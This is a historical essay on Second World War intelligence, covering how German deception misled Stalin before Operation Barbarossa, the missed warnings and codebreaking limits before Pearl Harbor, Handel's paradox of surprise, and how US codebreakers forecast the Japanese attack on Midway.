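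The German high command could not hide three million men, so it gave false explanations for their presence. It first leaked that the troops in the east were on manoeuvres for Operation Sea Lion, the planned invasion of Britain. In February 1941 it added two more deceptions, Shark and Harpoon, which simulated preparations for invading Britain from France and Norway. Ziemke writes in *Stalin Deceived* that these deceptions offered the Soviet Union several wrong conclusions it would find somewhat reassuring, such as that Hitler had not yet made up his mind.

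The most successful story was that the build-up was a bluff, and that Hitler would demand territory or supplies from Stalin and threaten war if he refused. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, told British contacts that he had drawn up the list of demands himself. The propaganda ministry spread a rumour that Hitler wanted a 99-year lease on Ukraine. Soviet agents picked all this up and reported that both war and blackmail were coming. Each additional trainload of German soldiers was as consistent with blackmail as with invasion, so more reports of troops did not help show which was true.

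Whaley argues that Stalin was surprised because this campaign led him to a definite wrong answer, whereas historians of Pearl Harbor have more often blamed the difficulty of picking out true signals from a mass of irrelevant ones. Whaley later compared 168 battles between 1914 and 1968. Of the 61 in which the attacker achieved strategic surprise, he could attribute only four to secrecy alone, while deception was the main cause or a significant factor in 82 percent. A summary of these figures appeared with Davis and Grabo's *Deception*, an article in the CIA's journal. The figures make it plausible that deception mattered in 1941, but they do not measure its effect, because an army that plans a deception carefully probably plans the rest of its attack carefully too.

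The deception also fit what Stalin already believed. He distrusted British warnings because he thought, correctly, that Britain wanted to draw him into the war. He knew that Germany had lost the First World War fighting on two fronts, and inferred that Hitler would not attack him before defeating Britain. But Hitler had considered the same problem and decided that he had to defeat the Soviet Union before the United States joined Britain in the war.

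By 21 June Germany had not asked for any concessions, which counted against the theory that it was using the threat of war to blackmail the Soviet Union into making them. That day Moscow repeatedly telephoned its embassy in Berlin, pressing the ambassador to see the German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who had left the capital to avoid him. A Soviet spy in the German embassy in Moscow reported that its staff expected war that night. German merchant ships had left the port of Riga without finishing loading or unloading. These events would be odd if Hitler was about to open negotiations.

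### Subordinates who wrote for Stalin

Ivan Proskurov, an air force officer who became head of Soviet military intelligence in 1939, insisted on telling Stalin the truth. Stalin dismissed him in July 1940, and the Soviet authorities shot him in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, prospered. HistoryNet's *What Stalin Knew*, another review of Murphy's book, explains that Golikov did what he could to support Stalin's views by rejecting warnings as British or German disinformation.

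In March 1941 Golikov gave Stalin an assessment that set out several accurate accounts of the German plans. He concluded, however, that Germany would most probably turn east only after defeating Britain or making peace with it, and that talk of war that spring was disinformation. A second article on Weapons and Warfare calls this assessment notorious and leaves open whether Golikov believed it or was pandering to Stalin. Golikov, who was responsible for interpreting the intelligence, knew what had happened to his predecessor. In Keegan's terms, acquisition and delivery succeeded, but acceptance and interpretation failed.

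Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, did something similar. On 2 June he sent Stalin a very detailed description of the German deployments, but added that if Germany really wanted a war with the Soviet Union, it would probably first reach an agreement with Britain. Anderson (2000) quotes this report in his review of *Grand Delusion*, the historian Gabriel Gorodetsky's study of Stalin's decisions, and remarks that accurate facts often came with reassuring predictions.

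Golikov's numbers were misleading as well. On 21 June he estimated that Germany had 120 to 122 divisions facing the Soviet Union and 122 to 126 facing Britain, which made it look as though Hitler had not chosen between them. Germany actually had 154 divisions in the east, or about 200 including those of its allies. Sorge's figure of 150, which Moscow had received weeks earlier, was much closer.

Stalin rejected warnings of a German attack and insulted some of the people who sent them. Moscow filed Sorge's dispatch of 1 June with telegrams "intended as provocations". HistoryNet records that Stalin had dismissed an earlier warning from Sorge as the work of "a shit" who had set himself up with brothels in Japan. On 17 June the head of state security forwarded a report from an agent in German air force headquarters, who said that preparations were complete and the attack could come at any time.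 Stalin wrote on the report that this "source" could go to his whore of a mother, and called him a disinformer. When the Soviet ambassador in Berlin finally reported that an invasion was imminent, Stalin decided that British agents had fooled the ambassador.

Fear also distorted what the generals thought. Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the general staff, later recalled that anyone who told Stalin plainly that he was wrong might be taken straight off "to have coffee with Beria". On the evening of 21 June, Zhukov and the defence commissar, Semyon Timoshenko, went to see Stalin after another German deserter had warned of an attack within hours. Both could see that Germany was ready to invade. But when Stalin disagreed, they took his confidence as a sign that he had better information, although his advisers were repeating his own opinion back to him.

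According to Haslam (2000), in *Stalin and the German invasion of Russia 1941*, Stalin had executed many of his best foreign intelligence officers in the late 1930s, and Moscow had no contact with its agents in London for all of 1940. It also had nobody in Hitler's inner circle who could have exposed the deception. Even Sorge's reports may have reached Moscow incomplete, because his radio operator had lost enthusiasm for the work and was cutting them.

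### Refusal to believe, or a losing bet

Murphy argues that Stalin had the warnings and refused to believe them. According to the Publishers Weekly review of *What Stalin Knew*, Murphy's view is that Stalin knew virtually everything for months and barred the army from taking elementary precautions. Murphy does not deny that Soviet intelligence passed on false reports or that officials altered true ones. But he thinks these problems cannot explain the disaster, because even the most servile officials found it hard to stop the flow of accurate reports. Steury agrees that the intelligence services served Stalin well and that he alone was responsible.

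Murphy also relies on two letters that Hitler is supposed to have sent Stalin. In the second, dated 14 May 1941, Hitler says that his troops are in the east to escape British bombing and to conceal preparations for invading Britain, and he promises on his honour not to attack. Steury finds the letters hard to dismiss. HistoryNet's reviewer says that Murphy's short discussion of them "raises more questions than it answers". Murphy's case does not depend on the letters, because other evidence documents the deception well.

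Gorodetsky portrays a more rational Stalin. In his account, Stalin wanted to stay out of the war until a peace conference, which he expected by 1942, and the intelligence he received was ambiguous enough to support that hope. He appeased Hitler to gain time and took some belated steps to prepare the army. Gorodetsky still blames him for deluding himself and for frightening his analysts, but argues that a safe alternative is hard to find even in hindsight.

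A simple model shows why a ruler might hold back despite good warnings. Let p be the probability that Germany has already decided to attack, L the losses that a full alert would prevent, r the chance that the alert would provoke a war that would not otherwise happen, and W the cost of that war. The alert is worthwhile if

p × L > (1 − p) × r × W

Suppose L is 20 and W is 100. If r is 0.3, the ruler should order the alert only if he thinks the chance of a planned attack is above 60 percent. If r is 0.02, he should order it at anything above about 9 percent. Agents' warnings were evidence about p, the chance of a planned attack, but Stalin's decision depended just as much on r, the chance that an alert would provoke a war, which he thought was high. Roberts suggests that he may have been thinking of 1914, when Russian mobilisation led Germany to mobilise too. Stalin also believed that German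 generals were keener on war than Hitler, because in 1939 they had advanced past the agreed line in Poland and Hitler had ordered them back. When Timoshenko and Zhukov told him about the deserter, he asked whether German generals had sent the man to provoke a conflict.

The model only partly supports Gorodetsky's argument. Some precautions, such as dispersing aircraft or distributing ammunition, would have been almost invisible to the Germans, so r was small for these precautions whatever Stalin thought about a general mobilisation. He was also letting German planes photograph his airfields and troops, partly because he hoped the size of the Red Army would deter Hitler.

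Haslam objects to calling Stalin "rational and level-headed". He argues that a level-headed ruler would not have destroyed much of his own officer corps and intelligence service while Germany and Japan were expanding, or seen Churchill's Britain as a threat. Anderson doubts that Stalin had as few options as Gorodetsky suggests. Stalin himself created one of the main obstacles to better relations with Britain by demanding that it recognise the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states.

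A third view is that nobody could have drawn a confident conclusion from such mixed reports. *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, a page on a Second World War history site, describes how Stalin received both warnings of a June attack and reports that those warnings were a British provocation, while his intelligence agencies disagreed about both. The weakness of this view is that Stalin had helped to produce the disagreement by rewarding officials who called the warnings provocations.

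British intelligence analysts were watching the same build-up and had no reason to fear Stalin, yet they too thought the German troops were there to put pressure on Moscow. Gorodetsky says that neither they nor Churchill fully grasped how likely a German-Soviet war was until the end of May. Many British officials clung to the ultimatum theory even after reading German orders in Enigma decrypts. Stalin's mistake was therefore a common one until late May, but it was much less excusable in the last three weeks before the invasion, because by then the British had largely changed their minds and he had not.

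June 1941 also bears on the dispute between Betts and Dahl over who is usually at fault when a warning fails. Dahl can point to the fourteen wrong dates. But on the last evening, several independent sources gave Stalin a warning that was precise about time and place, and he still looked for a reason to reject it, which favours Betts. The answer affects what a better adviser could have done for him. A very able analyst might have noticed that the expected ultimatum had not come and pointed out that blackmail could not explain its absence. Stalin might still not have listened, because he treated disagreement as evidence that someone had deceived the person who disagreed.

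### What belief would have bought

The Soviet Union had about 2.7 million men in the west, with 10,400 tanks and 9,500 aircraft, against the invaders' 3,600 tanks and 2,700 aircraft. But only the invaders had taken up firing positions. Stalin had allowed some secret troop movements towards the border and, very late, the camouflage of airfields and depots. He would not let units occupy their combat positions, and he forbade Soviet planes to fly within six miles of the frontier.

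(One revisionist thesis, made popular by Viktor Suvorov's book *Icebreaker*, holds that Stalin was about to attack first and Hitler forestalled him, but most historians reject it as unsubstantiated.)

German commandos crossed the border the night before the invasion to attack Red Army communications, as Freemann describes. In the opening days, German aircraft caught thousands of Soviet planes on the ground. By 26 June the Soviet commander of the Western Front had lost radio contact with Moscow, and by 28 June German troops were in Minsk, the capital of Soviet Belarus, according to The New York Review of Books. German armoured units encircled hundreds of thousands of Soviet soldiers.

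If Stalin had believed the warnings a few days before the invasion, crews could have dispersed their aircraft and kept fighters ready, which would probably have saved many of the planes. The encirclements resulted more from the Red Army's own planning. It intended to meet an attack with rapid counter-offensives, so it kept most of its forces close to the border and neglected defence in depth. Its planners also assumed that they would have several weeks to mobilise before the main battles, although the German campaigns in Poland and France had shown otherwise. Roberts therefore blames the high command as well as Stalin. If Stalin had believed the warnings on 21 June and let the generals carry out their plans, they might have sent even more men forward to be encircled.

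The warnings would have been more useful if Stalin had believed them earlier. Between the first report in December and the invasion in June, the Soviet Union had time to move forces back from the border, prepare defensive lines and rehearse a retreat, but not to replace the experienced officers Stalin had killed. By 1941, 85 percent of the officer corps was 35 or younger, and only about half of all officers had completed a military school. Gorodetsky thinks that even a pre-emptive Soviet strike would have softened the German blow without averting it. That seems right, but softening the blow could have saved a great many lives in a war that killed 27 million Soviet people.

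The surprise decided the first battles but not the war, partly because Germany had an intelligence failure of its own. Hitler had misled Stalin about when the attack would come, but he badly underestimated how much the Soviet Union could lose and keep fighting. In 1942 he told the Finnish commander, Carl Gustaf Mannerheim, that German forces had already destroyed more than 34,000 Soviet tanks, and that he would once have called anyone who said a country could start a war with 35,000 crazy. He added that he would have invaded even if he had known. Steury, who quotes the conversation, concludes that Hitler's intelligence services served him worse than Stalin's did.

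### Sorge's reports on Japan

After the invasion Stalin began to take Sorge seriously. He needed to know whether Japan would attack from the east, because if it did not, he could move soldiers from Siberia to fight the Germans. Sorge's main informant was Hotsumi Ozaki, an expert on China who advised the Japanese prime minister. Ozaki learned that a council held in the emperor's presence on 2 July had decided that Japan would advance south, against British, American and Dutch possessions.

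On 12 July Sorge reported that Japan would stay neutral if the Red Army held out, but would certainly join the war if the Red Army was defeated. The copy of this telegram in the military archives bears Stalin's initials. By August, however, Sorge was reporting that Japan had no desire to attack the Soviet Far East, and on 23 August he added that many Japanese soldiers were receiving short trousers, which suggested they were going somewhere tropical. Japanese police arrested him in October, and Japan hanged him and Ozaki in 1944.

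Large numbers of Soviet troops began moving west towards the end of September. In one version of the story, Sorge's reports led Stalin to move more than half of his available soldiers in Siberia to defend Moscow, and these troops stopped the Germans outside the city that winter. Oleson concludes more cautiously that the reports apparently influenced Stalin's decisions, but that their actual value remains hidden in the files of Soviet military intelligence.

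Nigel Askey, a historian of the campaign, checked the story against the records of individual divisions and found that 28 went west from the Urals, Siberia, Central Asia and the Far East between 23 June and the end of 1941. He argues in *The Siberian Divisions and the Battle for Moscow in 1941-42* that Sorge could have influenced only the 14 that moved in August or later. The other 14 left while Japan's intentions were still uncertain. On Oleson's list of the later 14, nine came from the Far East and Transbaikal, the regions that faced Japanese forces in Manchuria, and five came from farther away. The army spread the divisions along the front from Finland to southern Ukraine rather than sending them all to Moscow. Askey calls the belief that they stopped the Germans at Moscow largely a myth.

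His count sets an upper limit on the number of divisions that Sorge's reports could have let Stalin move from the east, but we can't tell from it how many he would have kept there without them. Stalin may also have had the same information from elsewhere. In Pons and colleagues, Haslam writes that by the late 1930s Moscow was reading Japan's diplomatic and military messages. If it still could in 1941, Sorge may only have confirmed the decrypts.

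## The warnings before Pearl Harbor, 1941

In early December 1941, the United States government was reading Japan's diplomatic messages and expected war within days, but it did not know that Japan would attack Hawaii. On Sunday, 7 December, six Japanese aircraft carriers arrived undetected 220 miles north of Oahu and launched two waves of aircraft against the US Pacific Fleet in Pearl Harbor. *Pearl Harbor* (Correll, 2016) puts the American losses at 2,403 dead and 18 ships sunk or badly damaged, including eight battleships.

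### What the codebreakers could read

Japan's foreign ministry enciphered its most important messages on a machine that the Americans called Purple. It came into use in February 1939, and a US Army team under William Friedman took about eighteen months to solve it and build a copy. The Americans used the name Magic for the intelligence they got from Japanese diplomatic ciphers.

Very few people saw the decrypted messages. NSA's *Pearl Harbor Revisited* lists the recipients as the White House, the secretaries of state, war and the navy, the heads of the two services and a few of their staff. Officials kept the messages in Washington, partly to protect the source, so Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, and General Walter Short, who commanded the army in Hawaii, did not receive them. A Purple machine intended for Hawaii went to the British instead.

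The Japanese navy had its own systems. The main one, which the Americans called JN-25, was a code with a cipher on top. A clerk looked up each word or phrase in a book of about 30,000 five-digit groups, then took a number from a book of random digits and added it to the group without carrying. If the group was 48213 and the random number was 70954, the clerk sent 18167. Parker explains in *A New View of Pearl Harbor* that American codebreakers understood the system well enough to strip off the random numbers. That left them with groups such as 48213, whose meanings they usually had not worked out. The few current messages they could read reported ships arriving or leaving.

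Magic could not fill this gap, because Tokyo did not tell its diplomats where the fleet was. Its messages to them covered the negotiations in Washington and spying on American ships and aircraft. Working on these messages also occupied most of the US Navy's codebreakers and linguists. In 1940 the navy could spare two to five people for JN-25.

At Pearl Harbor, a unit under Commander Joseph Rochefort tracked the Japanese fleet by traffic analysis. From July it correctly reported that ships and aircraft were gathering for an advance to the south. About three weeks before the attack, the Japanese changed their call signs and their way of addressing messages, and Rochefort's analysts lost much of what they had learned. Commanders had never fully trusted traffic analysis, and Parker says they treated its results more as an elaborate rumour than as intelligence.

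Between early September and 4 December the navy intercepted 26,581 Japanese naval messages that it could not read in time. When analysts translated some of them in 1945 and 1946, they found carrier crews preparing to fire torpedoes at anchored battleships, and practising refuelling at sea for a very long voyage. (Kimmel had been convinced that torpedoes dropped from aircraft could not run in water as shallow as Pearl Harbor's.)

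Parker concludes that a shortage of codebreakers, not Japanese radio silence, kept the Americans ignorant. The Japanese sent most of the revealing messages before the silence began in late November, which supports his conclusion. But he chose his evidence knowing what had happened. His longer history for NSA reprints 72 of the 26,581 messages, or about one in 370, and an analyst in November 1941 would have had to pick those 72 out from the rest.

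### From the harbour grid to the radar screen

In January 1941 the American ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, reported hearing from the Peruvian minister that Japan planned a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor if trouble broke out with the United States. The *Index of Exhibits* from the congressional hearings shows that the navy passed this on to the fleet's commander on 1 February. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* notes that the United States had no good way to investigate the report, and nobody acted on it.

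In late September Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. Codebreakers in Washington had the text by 9 October. In November they intercepted another message, asking for such reports twice a week. Kimmel and Short learned of neither message. Correll blames Rear Admiral Richmond Turner, the navy's chief of war plans, who insisted on keeping the first one within his own office. In January Turner had drafted a letter warning that Japan might well begin a war with a surprise attack on the fleet at Pearl Harbor.

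On 27 November the chief of naval operations, Admiral Harold Stark, sent Kimmel a dispatch "to be considered a war warning". Stark expected an aggressive move within days, and listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and Borneo as possible targets. Kimmel later said he had not known exactly what to make of the term "war warning". General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, told Short that hostile action was possible at any moment. Short thought sabotage was the main danger. He had his aircraft parked close together so that his men could guard them, and had their ammunition boxed and stored.

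By then the Americans were losing track of the carriers. On 26 November the intercept station in the Philippines reported that they were all still in Japanese home waters. That day they left the Kuril Islands for Hawaii, with their radio transmitters disabled. On 1 December the Japanese navy changed all its ships' call signs for the second time in a month, although call signs normally lasted six months. On 2 December Rochefort's unit described its information on the carriers as an "almost complete blank". Kimmel knew this but did not tell Short. In Washington the Office of Naval Intelligence took the silence to mean that the carriers were in port.

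Both commanders then learned that Japanese embassies and consulates were destroying their codes. On 6 and 7 December, codebreakers in Washington decrypted a fourteen-part message from Tokyo to the Japanese embassy. The message broke off the negotiations but did not declare war or mention Hawaii. Tokyo told the ambassador to deliver it at 1 p.m. on Sunday, which was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii. Marshall sent the Pacific commands another warning, but Short received it after the attack.

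At about 6:45 that morning the American destroyer Ward sank a small submarine near the entrance to Pearl Harbor. The captain radioed a report within minutes, but there had been many false submarine sightings, and officers ashore spent most of the next hour trying to confirm this one. Nobody told Short about the report. Kimmel heard of it at about 7:40 and was still waiting for confirmation when the bombs fell.

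Short had ordered his radar crews to operate only from 4 to 7 a.m. One operator stayed on for extra practice and at 7:02 detected aircraft 136 miles to the north. He reported them to the army's information centre, which had hardly any staff that morning and dismissed the report as a mistake. American B-17 bombers were also due from California and could have explained the approaching aircraft. The first bombs fell 53 minutes after the radar detection.

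### Signals and noise

The most influential account of these failures is *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), by Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the research organisation RAND. She called evidence that pointed to the attack "signals" and irrelevant or misleading evidence "noise". She argued that the Americans had many signals but could not pick them out from the noise until the attack showed which evidence mattered.

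Stanford University Press' summary of Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* describes the warnings as pieces of a puzzle scattered among several agencies. Some were lost among signs that Japan would move south or into Siberia, and bureaucracy or secrecy delayed others. Wohlstetter, writing after the attack, could see all the pieces together. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*, she drew largely on the 39 published volumes of the 1945–46 U.S. congressional inquiry, which examined 43 witnesses and took some 15,000 pages of testimony.

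The request for a grid of the harbour is a good test of her argument. Tokyo was also asking its agents about ships and aircraft in Panama, Manila and the ports of the American west coast, so a question about Pearl Harbor was one of many. But the berth of each ship is information a pilot needs to choose a target, and it is of little use to a government that only wants to know whether a fleet has sailed. An attentive reader of the message could have noticed this in October, without hindsight.

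Much of the noise was also true. Japan was about to attack the Philippines and Malaya, which explained the troop convoys, the burning of codes and the end of the negotiations. The German bluff that fooled Stalin began to look doubtful when no ultimatum came. Nothing similar made American analysts doubt their theory, which was correct but left out Pearl Harbor.

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, used Bayes's rule, a formula for revising a probability as evidence arrives, to calculate what a careful analyst might have concluded. From documents of the time, they estimated an 85.5 percent chance that the carriers' next target was Manila Bay and a 9.5 percent chance that it was Oahu. They then divided the Pacific into regions and estimated, for each twelve-hour period, where the carriers might have gone and how likely radio silence was there.

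They put the chance of radio silence at 80 percent whether the carriers were in port or in the open ocean, so silence alone could not show whether the carriers had sailed. Near a target, they put it at only 50 percent. Each silent half-day therefore made it a little less likely that the carriers were approaching Manila, which was close to Japan, and more likely that they were heading somewhere distant. Even so, on 6 December the analyst would have put the chance of an attack on Oahu within a week at only 2.5 percent.

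This result favours Wohlstetter, but the right decision also depends on the losses at stake, as it did for Stalin. Leaving aside timing, an alert is worthwhile if the probability of an attack times the loss prevented is greater than the loss the alert itself would cause. Blum and Paté-Cornell set the loss from an alert at one hundred-thousandth of the loss prevented, and their model recommended an alert for Oahu on 2 December.

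They admit that these estimates of harm rest only on their own "sense of history", yet their recommendation depends heavily on the estimates. With a threshold of one in 100,000, Kimmel would have had to keep the fleet on alert almost permanently, cutting into the training it needed. If the harm from an alert were a fiftieth of the loss it prevented, the threshold would be 2 percent. The weekly risk would then not have justified an alert until around 6 December, too late to give the fleet the two days' notice they assume it needed.

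### Missing warning or neglected warning

Dahl blames most such disasters on a lack of precise warning, and he thinks most of the warnings before Pearl Harbor were too general to act on (summarised in Zhao, 2023, *On the Role of Intelligence in the Pacific Theater*). The requests for ship positions were among the few tactical warnings, but officials in Washington did not pass them on because they considered an attack on Pearl Harbor unrealistic. Dahl contrasts this with the Battle of Midway six months later, when the navy could read parts of JN-25 and its commanders acted on the information.

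His argument fits the information Kimmel and Short received better than the information Washington had. By the morning of 7 December, officials in Washington had one message that suggested a place and another that suggested a time. The time, 1 p.m. in Washington, was just after dawn in Hawaii but 2 a.m. in Manila, a poor hour for an air raid. Somebody who remembered the October message might have connected the two. But the connection would still have been a guess, and the last instructions arrived only hours before the attack.

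The case against the two commanders is that they did not need a precise warning. In March 1941 the heads of their own air forces, General Frederick Martin and Admiral Patrick Bellinger, had written that a fast raiding force might reach Hawaii "with no prior warning from our intelligence service". Kimmel had enough seaplanes to search about a third of the circle around Oahu. He sent most of them south and almost none north-west, the most likely direction of attack. On 22 November Japanese intelligence reported that American patrols north of the island were generally inadequate.

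Official inquiries moved towards a milder verdict on Admiral Kimmel and General Short. The Roberts commission accused both men of dereliction of duty within weeks of the attack. In 1946 the congressional committee decided that they had made "errors of judgment", and criticised Washington for telling them too little. In 1995 a Defense Department review under Edward Dorn also spread the blame beyond them, but held that they had received enough intelligence to justify more vigilance, which could have reduced the damage even if it had not prevented the attack.

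That seems fair, although Correll overstates the case when he writes that both men knew the main carrier force had left home waters. Naval intelligence still placed it there on 1 December.

The Japanese attack on the Philippines helps show how much difference a warning makes. Nine hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, when commanders in the Philippines had every reason to expect bombers, the Japanese caught the American air force there on the ground and destroyed or damaged about 100 aircraft. The Asiatic Fleet, based at Manila, lost only a gunboat and two patrol aircraft. NSA attributes much of the fleet's survival to intelligence, because its commander, Admiral Thomas Hart, followed the intercepts closely. But Hart had also moved his surface ships south after Washington rejected his plan to fight from Manila, so it is hard to tell which of his decisions were due to intelligence.

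Even the 53 minutes between the radar sighting and the attack would have given sailors in Hawaii time to man their guns, but Short's fighter squadrons were off duty for the weekend. With a few days' notice, commanders could have sent patrols north and had fighters ready to take off. But sending the battleships to sea might have been a mistake. The navy later raised the California and the West Virginia from the shallow harbour, which would have been impossible if aircraft from the six Japanese carriers had sunk them in deep water.

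### The claim that Roosevelt knew

Some writers believe that President Franklin Roosevelt knew of the attack in advance and let it happen so that the United States would enter the war. The best-known version of this claim is in John Toland's book *Infamy* (1982), which relied on Robert Ogg, a sailor in San Francisco who had plotted the source of some unidentified radio signals. Ogg later said that linking them to the Japanese carriers was pure guesswork. Two Soviet freighters were in the North Pacific at the time and may have sent the signals.

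Toland also revived a story that on 4 December the navy had intercepted "East wind rain", a phrase in a Japanese weather broadcast that would signal a crisis with the United States. Nobody ever produced the intercept. Japan did broadcast such a signal, but it came more than six hours after the attack began and referred to Britain.

Historians reject the theory that Roosevelt knew of the attack in advance and let it happen, mainly because no document shows that he knew and the naval messages from which he might have learned of it were not read until 1945. According to The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*, Wohlstetter found organisational ineptitude, not conspiracy. The supposed motive is weak too, since a Japanese attack on a prepared fleet would also have brought the United States into the war.

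### Handel's paradox

Michael Handel, a scholar of military surprise, argued that an attack that looks very risky becomes less risky because the defender thinks it unlikely and does not prepare for it. Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, applies this paradox to Pearl Harbor, where the boldness of the Japanese plan helped it succeed.

Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose a raid on a nearby base succeeds 60 percent of the time against an alert defender and 95 percent of the time against an unprepared one. For a distant base the figures are 30 and 90 percent, so the distant raid is riskier in either case. But if the defender has an 80 percent chance of being alert at the nearby base and only a 10 percent chance at the distant one, the overall chances of success are

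nearby: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 67 percent

distant: 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 84 percent

The Japanese carriers had to cross the North Pacific, refuel at sea and approach a heavily defended base without being seen. American planners thought Japan was more likely to strike in the western Pacific, so hardly anyone was searching the waters north of Hawaii.

Brenner adds that senior officers refused to hold a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought such an attack too improbable. This is hard to reconcile with Correll's statement that it had been a standard scenario in the fleet's annual exercises since 1928. If both are right, the officers could imagine the attack but did not expect it. The foreword to Wohlstetter's book calls this "a poverty of expectations", a habit of worrying about familiar dangers instead of likely ones.

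The paradox does not tell a defender which improbable attack to expect, and a navy that guarded equally against all of them would be weak everywhere. Brenner thinks an AI system could learn to account for the paradox but not eliminate it. Blum and Paté-Cornell's method partly answers the problem, because an analyst who multiplies each attack's probability by the damage it would do will still take Pearl Harbor seriously at a probability of half a percent. But their model depends on the starting probabilities people give it, so if an analyst had given an attack on Oahu a probability of zero, no amount of radio silence would have raised it.

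## Codebreaking at Midway, June 1942

Six months after Pearl Harbor, Joseph Rochefort's unit in Hawaii forecast that the Japanese carriers would strike next at Midway, an American atoll to the north-west, and predicted when. Admiral Chester Nimitz, the commander of the Pacific Fleet, believed the forecast and sent three carriers to wait near the atoll. On 4 June 1942 their aircraft wrecked four of the six carriers that had attacked Hawaii. The Americans lost one carrier, the Yorktown.

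### From code groups to a forecast

Weadon, in *The Battle of Midway*, estimates that American codebreakers could read only 10 to 15 percent of JN-25 before Pearl Harbor. They had improved a great deal by 26 May 1942, when Nimitz told Admiral Ernest King, the head of the navy, that the Americans were intercepting about 60 percent of the messages they could have and decoding 40 percent of those (quoted in Parker 1993, *A Priceless Advantage*). They were therefore decoding about a quarter of the traffic.

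They made progress partly because the Japanese used the same tables of random numbers over and over. Suppose one clerk turns 48213 into 18167 by adding 70954, and another adds the same number to the group 20551 and sends 90405. A codebreaker who subtracts the second cipher group from the first, without borrowing, gets 28762, which is also the difference between the two original groups because the random number cancels out. If he keeps a list of the differences between common groups, he may be able to look up 28762, identify both groups and recover the random number. He can then subtract that number from every other message in which a clerk used it.

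Traffic analysis filled some of the gaps. On 8 May Rochefort's unit, Hypo, noticed that four carriers were communicating as a group with battleships and cruisers from another fleet. It concluded that the Japanese had formed a new striking force under Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo. A decrypt the next day confirmed this by showing that destroyers had been ordered to escort the force. In another decrypt, published on 18 May, Nagumo asked for weather reports because he planned to attack from roughly the north-west.

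The messages referred to the target as "AF". The Japanese navy used groups of letters for places, and those beginning with A mostly stood for American ones, such as AK for Pearl Harbor. AF appeared in partly readable messages on 4 March, and American codebreakers on Corregidor, in the Philippines, identified it as Midway that month.

The date was harder to find because the Japanese enciphered dates separately. On 17 May King could only guess that the attack would come between 30 May and 10 June. Hypo worked out the date cipher on 25 May and applied it to older messages. Rochefort then predicted that the Japanese would attack the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska, on 3 June and Midway on 4 June. On 27 May the Japanese changed the cipher on JN-25, and the Americans could no longer read new messages. Hypo kept tracking the destroyer squadrons and other escorts by traffic analysis and direction finding,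 although the carriers kept radio silence.

The forecast's one large omission was Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the whole Japanese fleet and was following several hundred miles behind Nagumo with his battleships. American codebreakers in Melbourne had concluded on 21 May that he would not take direct command in any particular area, and Hypo did not locate him until 6 June. The mistake did no harm, because he was too far away to join the battle.

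### Washington's doubts and the water shortage

Analysts at the navy's codebreaking headquarters in Washington, under Commander John Redman, disagreed that AF was a place and thought the letters stood for a communications unit. For about a week in mid-May, people in Washington variously suspected that the target was Samoa, Hawaii or the American west coast. On 15 May King's headquarters sent Nimitz a message linking the force about to leave Japan to an offensive against north-east Australia, New Caledonia and Fiji in mid-June. Richmond Turner, still the navy's chief of war plans, probably wrote it.

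This was a reasonable guess, because Japan did plan to take New Caledonia, Fiji and Samoa to cut Australia off from the United States. But Turner also tried to settle disputes by rank. Around 20 May, during an argument about which Japanese admiral commanded the forces gathering in the north, he told Redman that the codebreakers were to "assume that Admiral Turner's views are correct". Redman never had the chance to carry out the order.

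Hypo settled the argument about AF with a trick. In Parker's *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway*, Donald Showers, then a young ensign at Hypo, recalls that his colleague Jasper Holmes thought of it. Holmes knew that Midway depended on machinery for its fresh water. The Americans sent instructions to the atoll by undersea cable, which the Japanese could not intercept, and Midway then radioed in plain language that it was short of water. On 22 May the codebreakers in Melbourne published a Japanese intelligence report that AF had enough water for only two weeks.

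Historians have doubted some of this. Parker found no order for the ruse in Nimitz's message files or war diary, and wrote in 1993 that no direct evidence of it existed. Showers, who wrote to Parker after reading this, remembered the scene vividly, but his memory was decades old and differed from Holmes's account about whose desk they had met at. The Melbourne translation is much stronger evidence, because the translator asked Hawaii to check whether the message from Midway was genuine.

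How much the ruse changed is less clear. Parker believes it ended the controversy, but he found no record of how the doubters in Washington responded. Nimitz and King had almost completely agreed about Midway by 16 May. That day Nimitz called the Enterprise and the Hornet back from the South Pacific, and two days later he told them and the Yorktown to hurry. Weadon writes that Nimitz began planning to move his carriers once he had the report about the water, but the ruse came too late to cause those orders. It may have made it easier for him to stand by them.

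### What Nimitz staked

Nimitz had few ships to risk. The Lexington had sunk in the Battle of the Coral Sea in early May, and the Yorktown had been damaged. According to his report to King, the U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Battle of Midway*, it seemed that only two carriers might be fit to fight. The Enterprise and the Hornet reached Pearl Harbor on 26 May and left on the 28th. The Yorktown arrived on the 27th, and Nimitz's staff feared it might have to go to a shipyard on the west coast, but repair crews at Pearl Harbor made it fit to fight in three days. The three carriers met north-east of Midway on 2 June.

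On 27 May Nimitz asked his intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, to put himself in the place of the Japanese commander and to be specific. In a passage from his memoir in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Countdown to Midway* (2009), Layton admits that much of his information was "speculation rather than hard fact". He told Nimitz that the carriers would probably attack on the morning of 4 June, coming from the north-west on a bearing of 325 degrees, and that scouts could sight them about 175 miles from Midway. On the day, an American flying boat reported two carriers on a bearing of 320 degrees at 180 miles. *H-006-1* (Cox, 2017) notes that their true position was a little further off.

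Nimitz had looked for reasons to doubt the forecast. The army commander in Hawaii, General Delos Emmons, wanted him to plan for what the Japanese were capable of doing, which included attacking Oahu, instead of what they seemed to intend. Nimitz assigned Captain James Steele to review Rochefort's and Layton's evidence and argue against it at every opportunity, but Steele never found enough to change Nimitz's mind.

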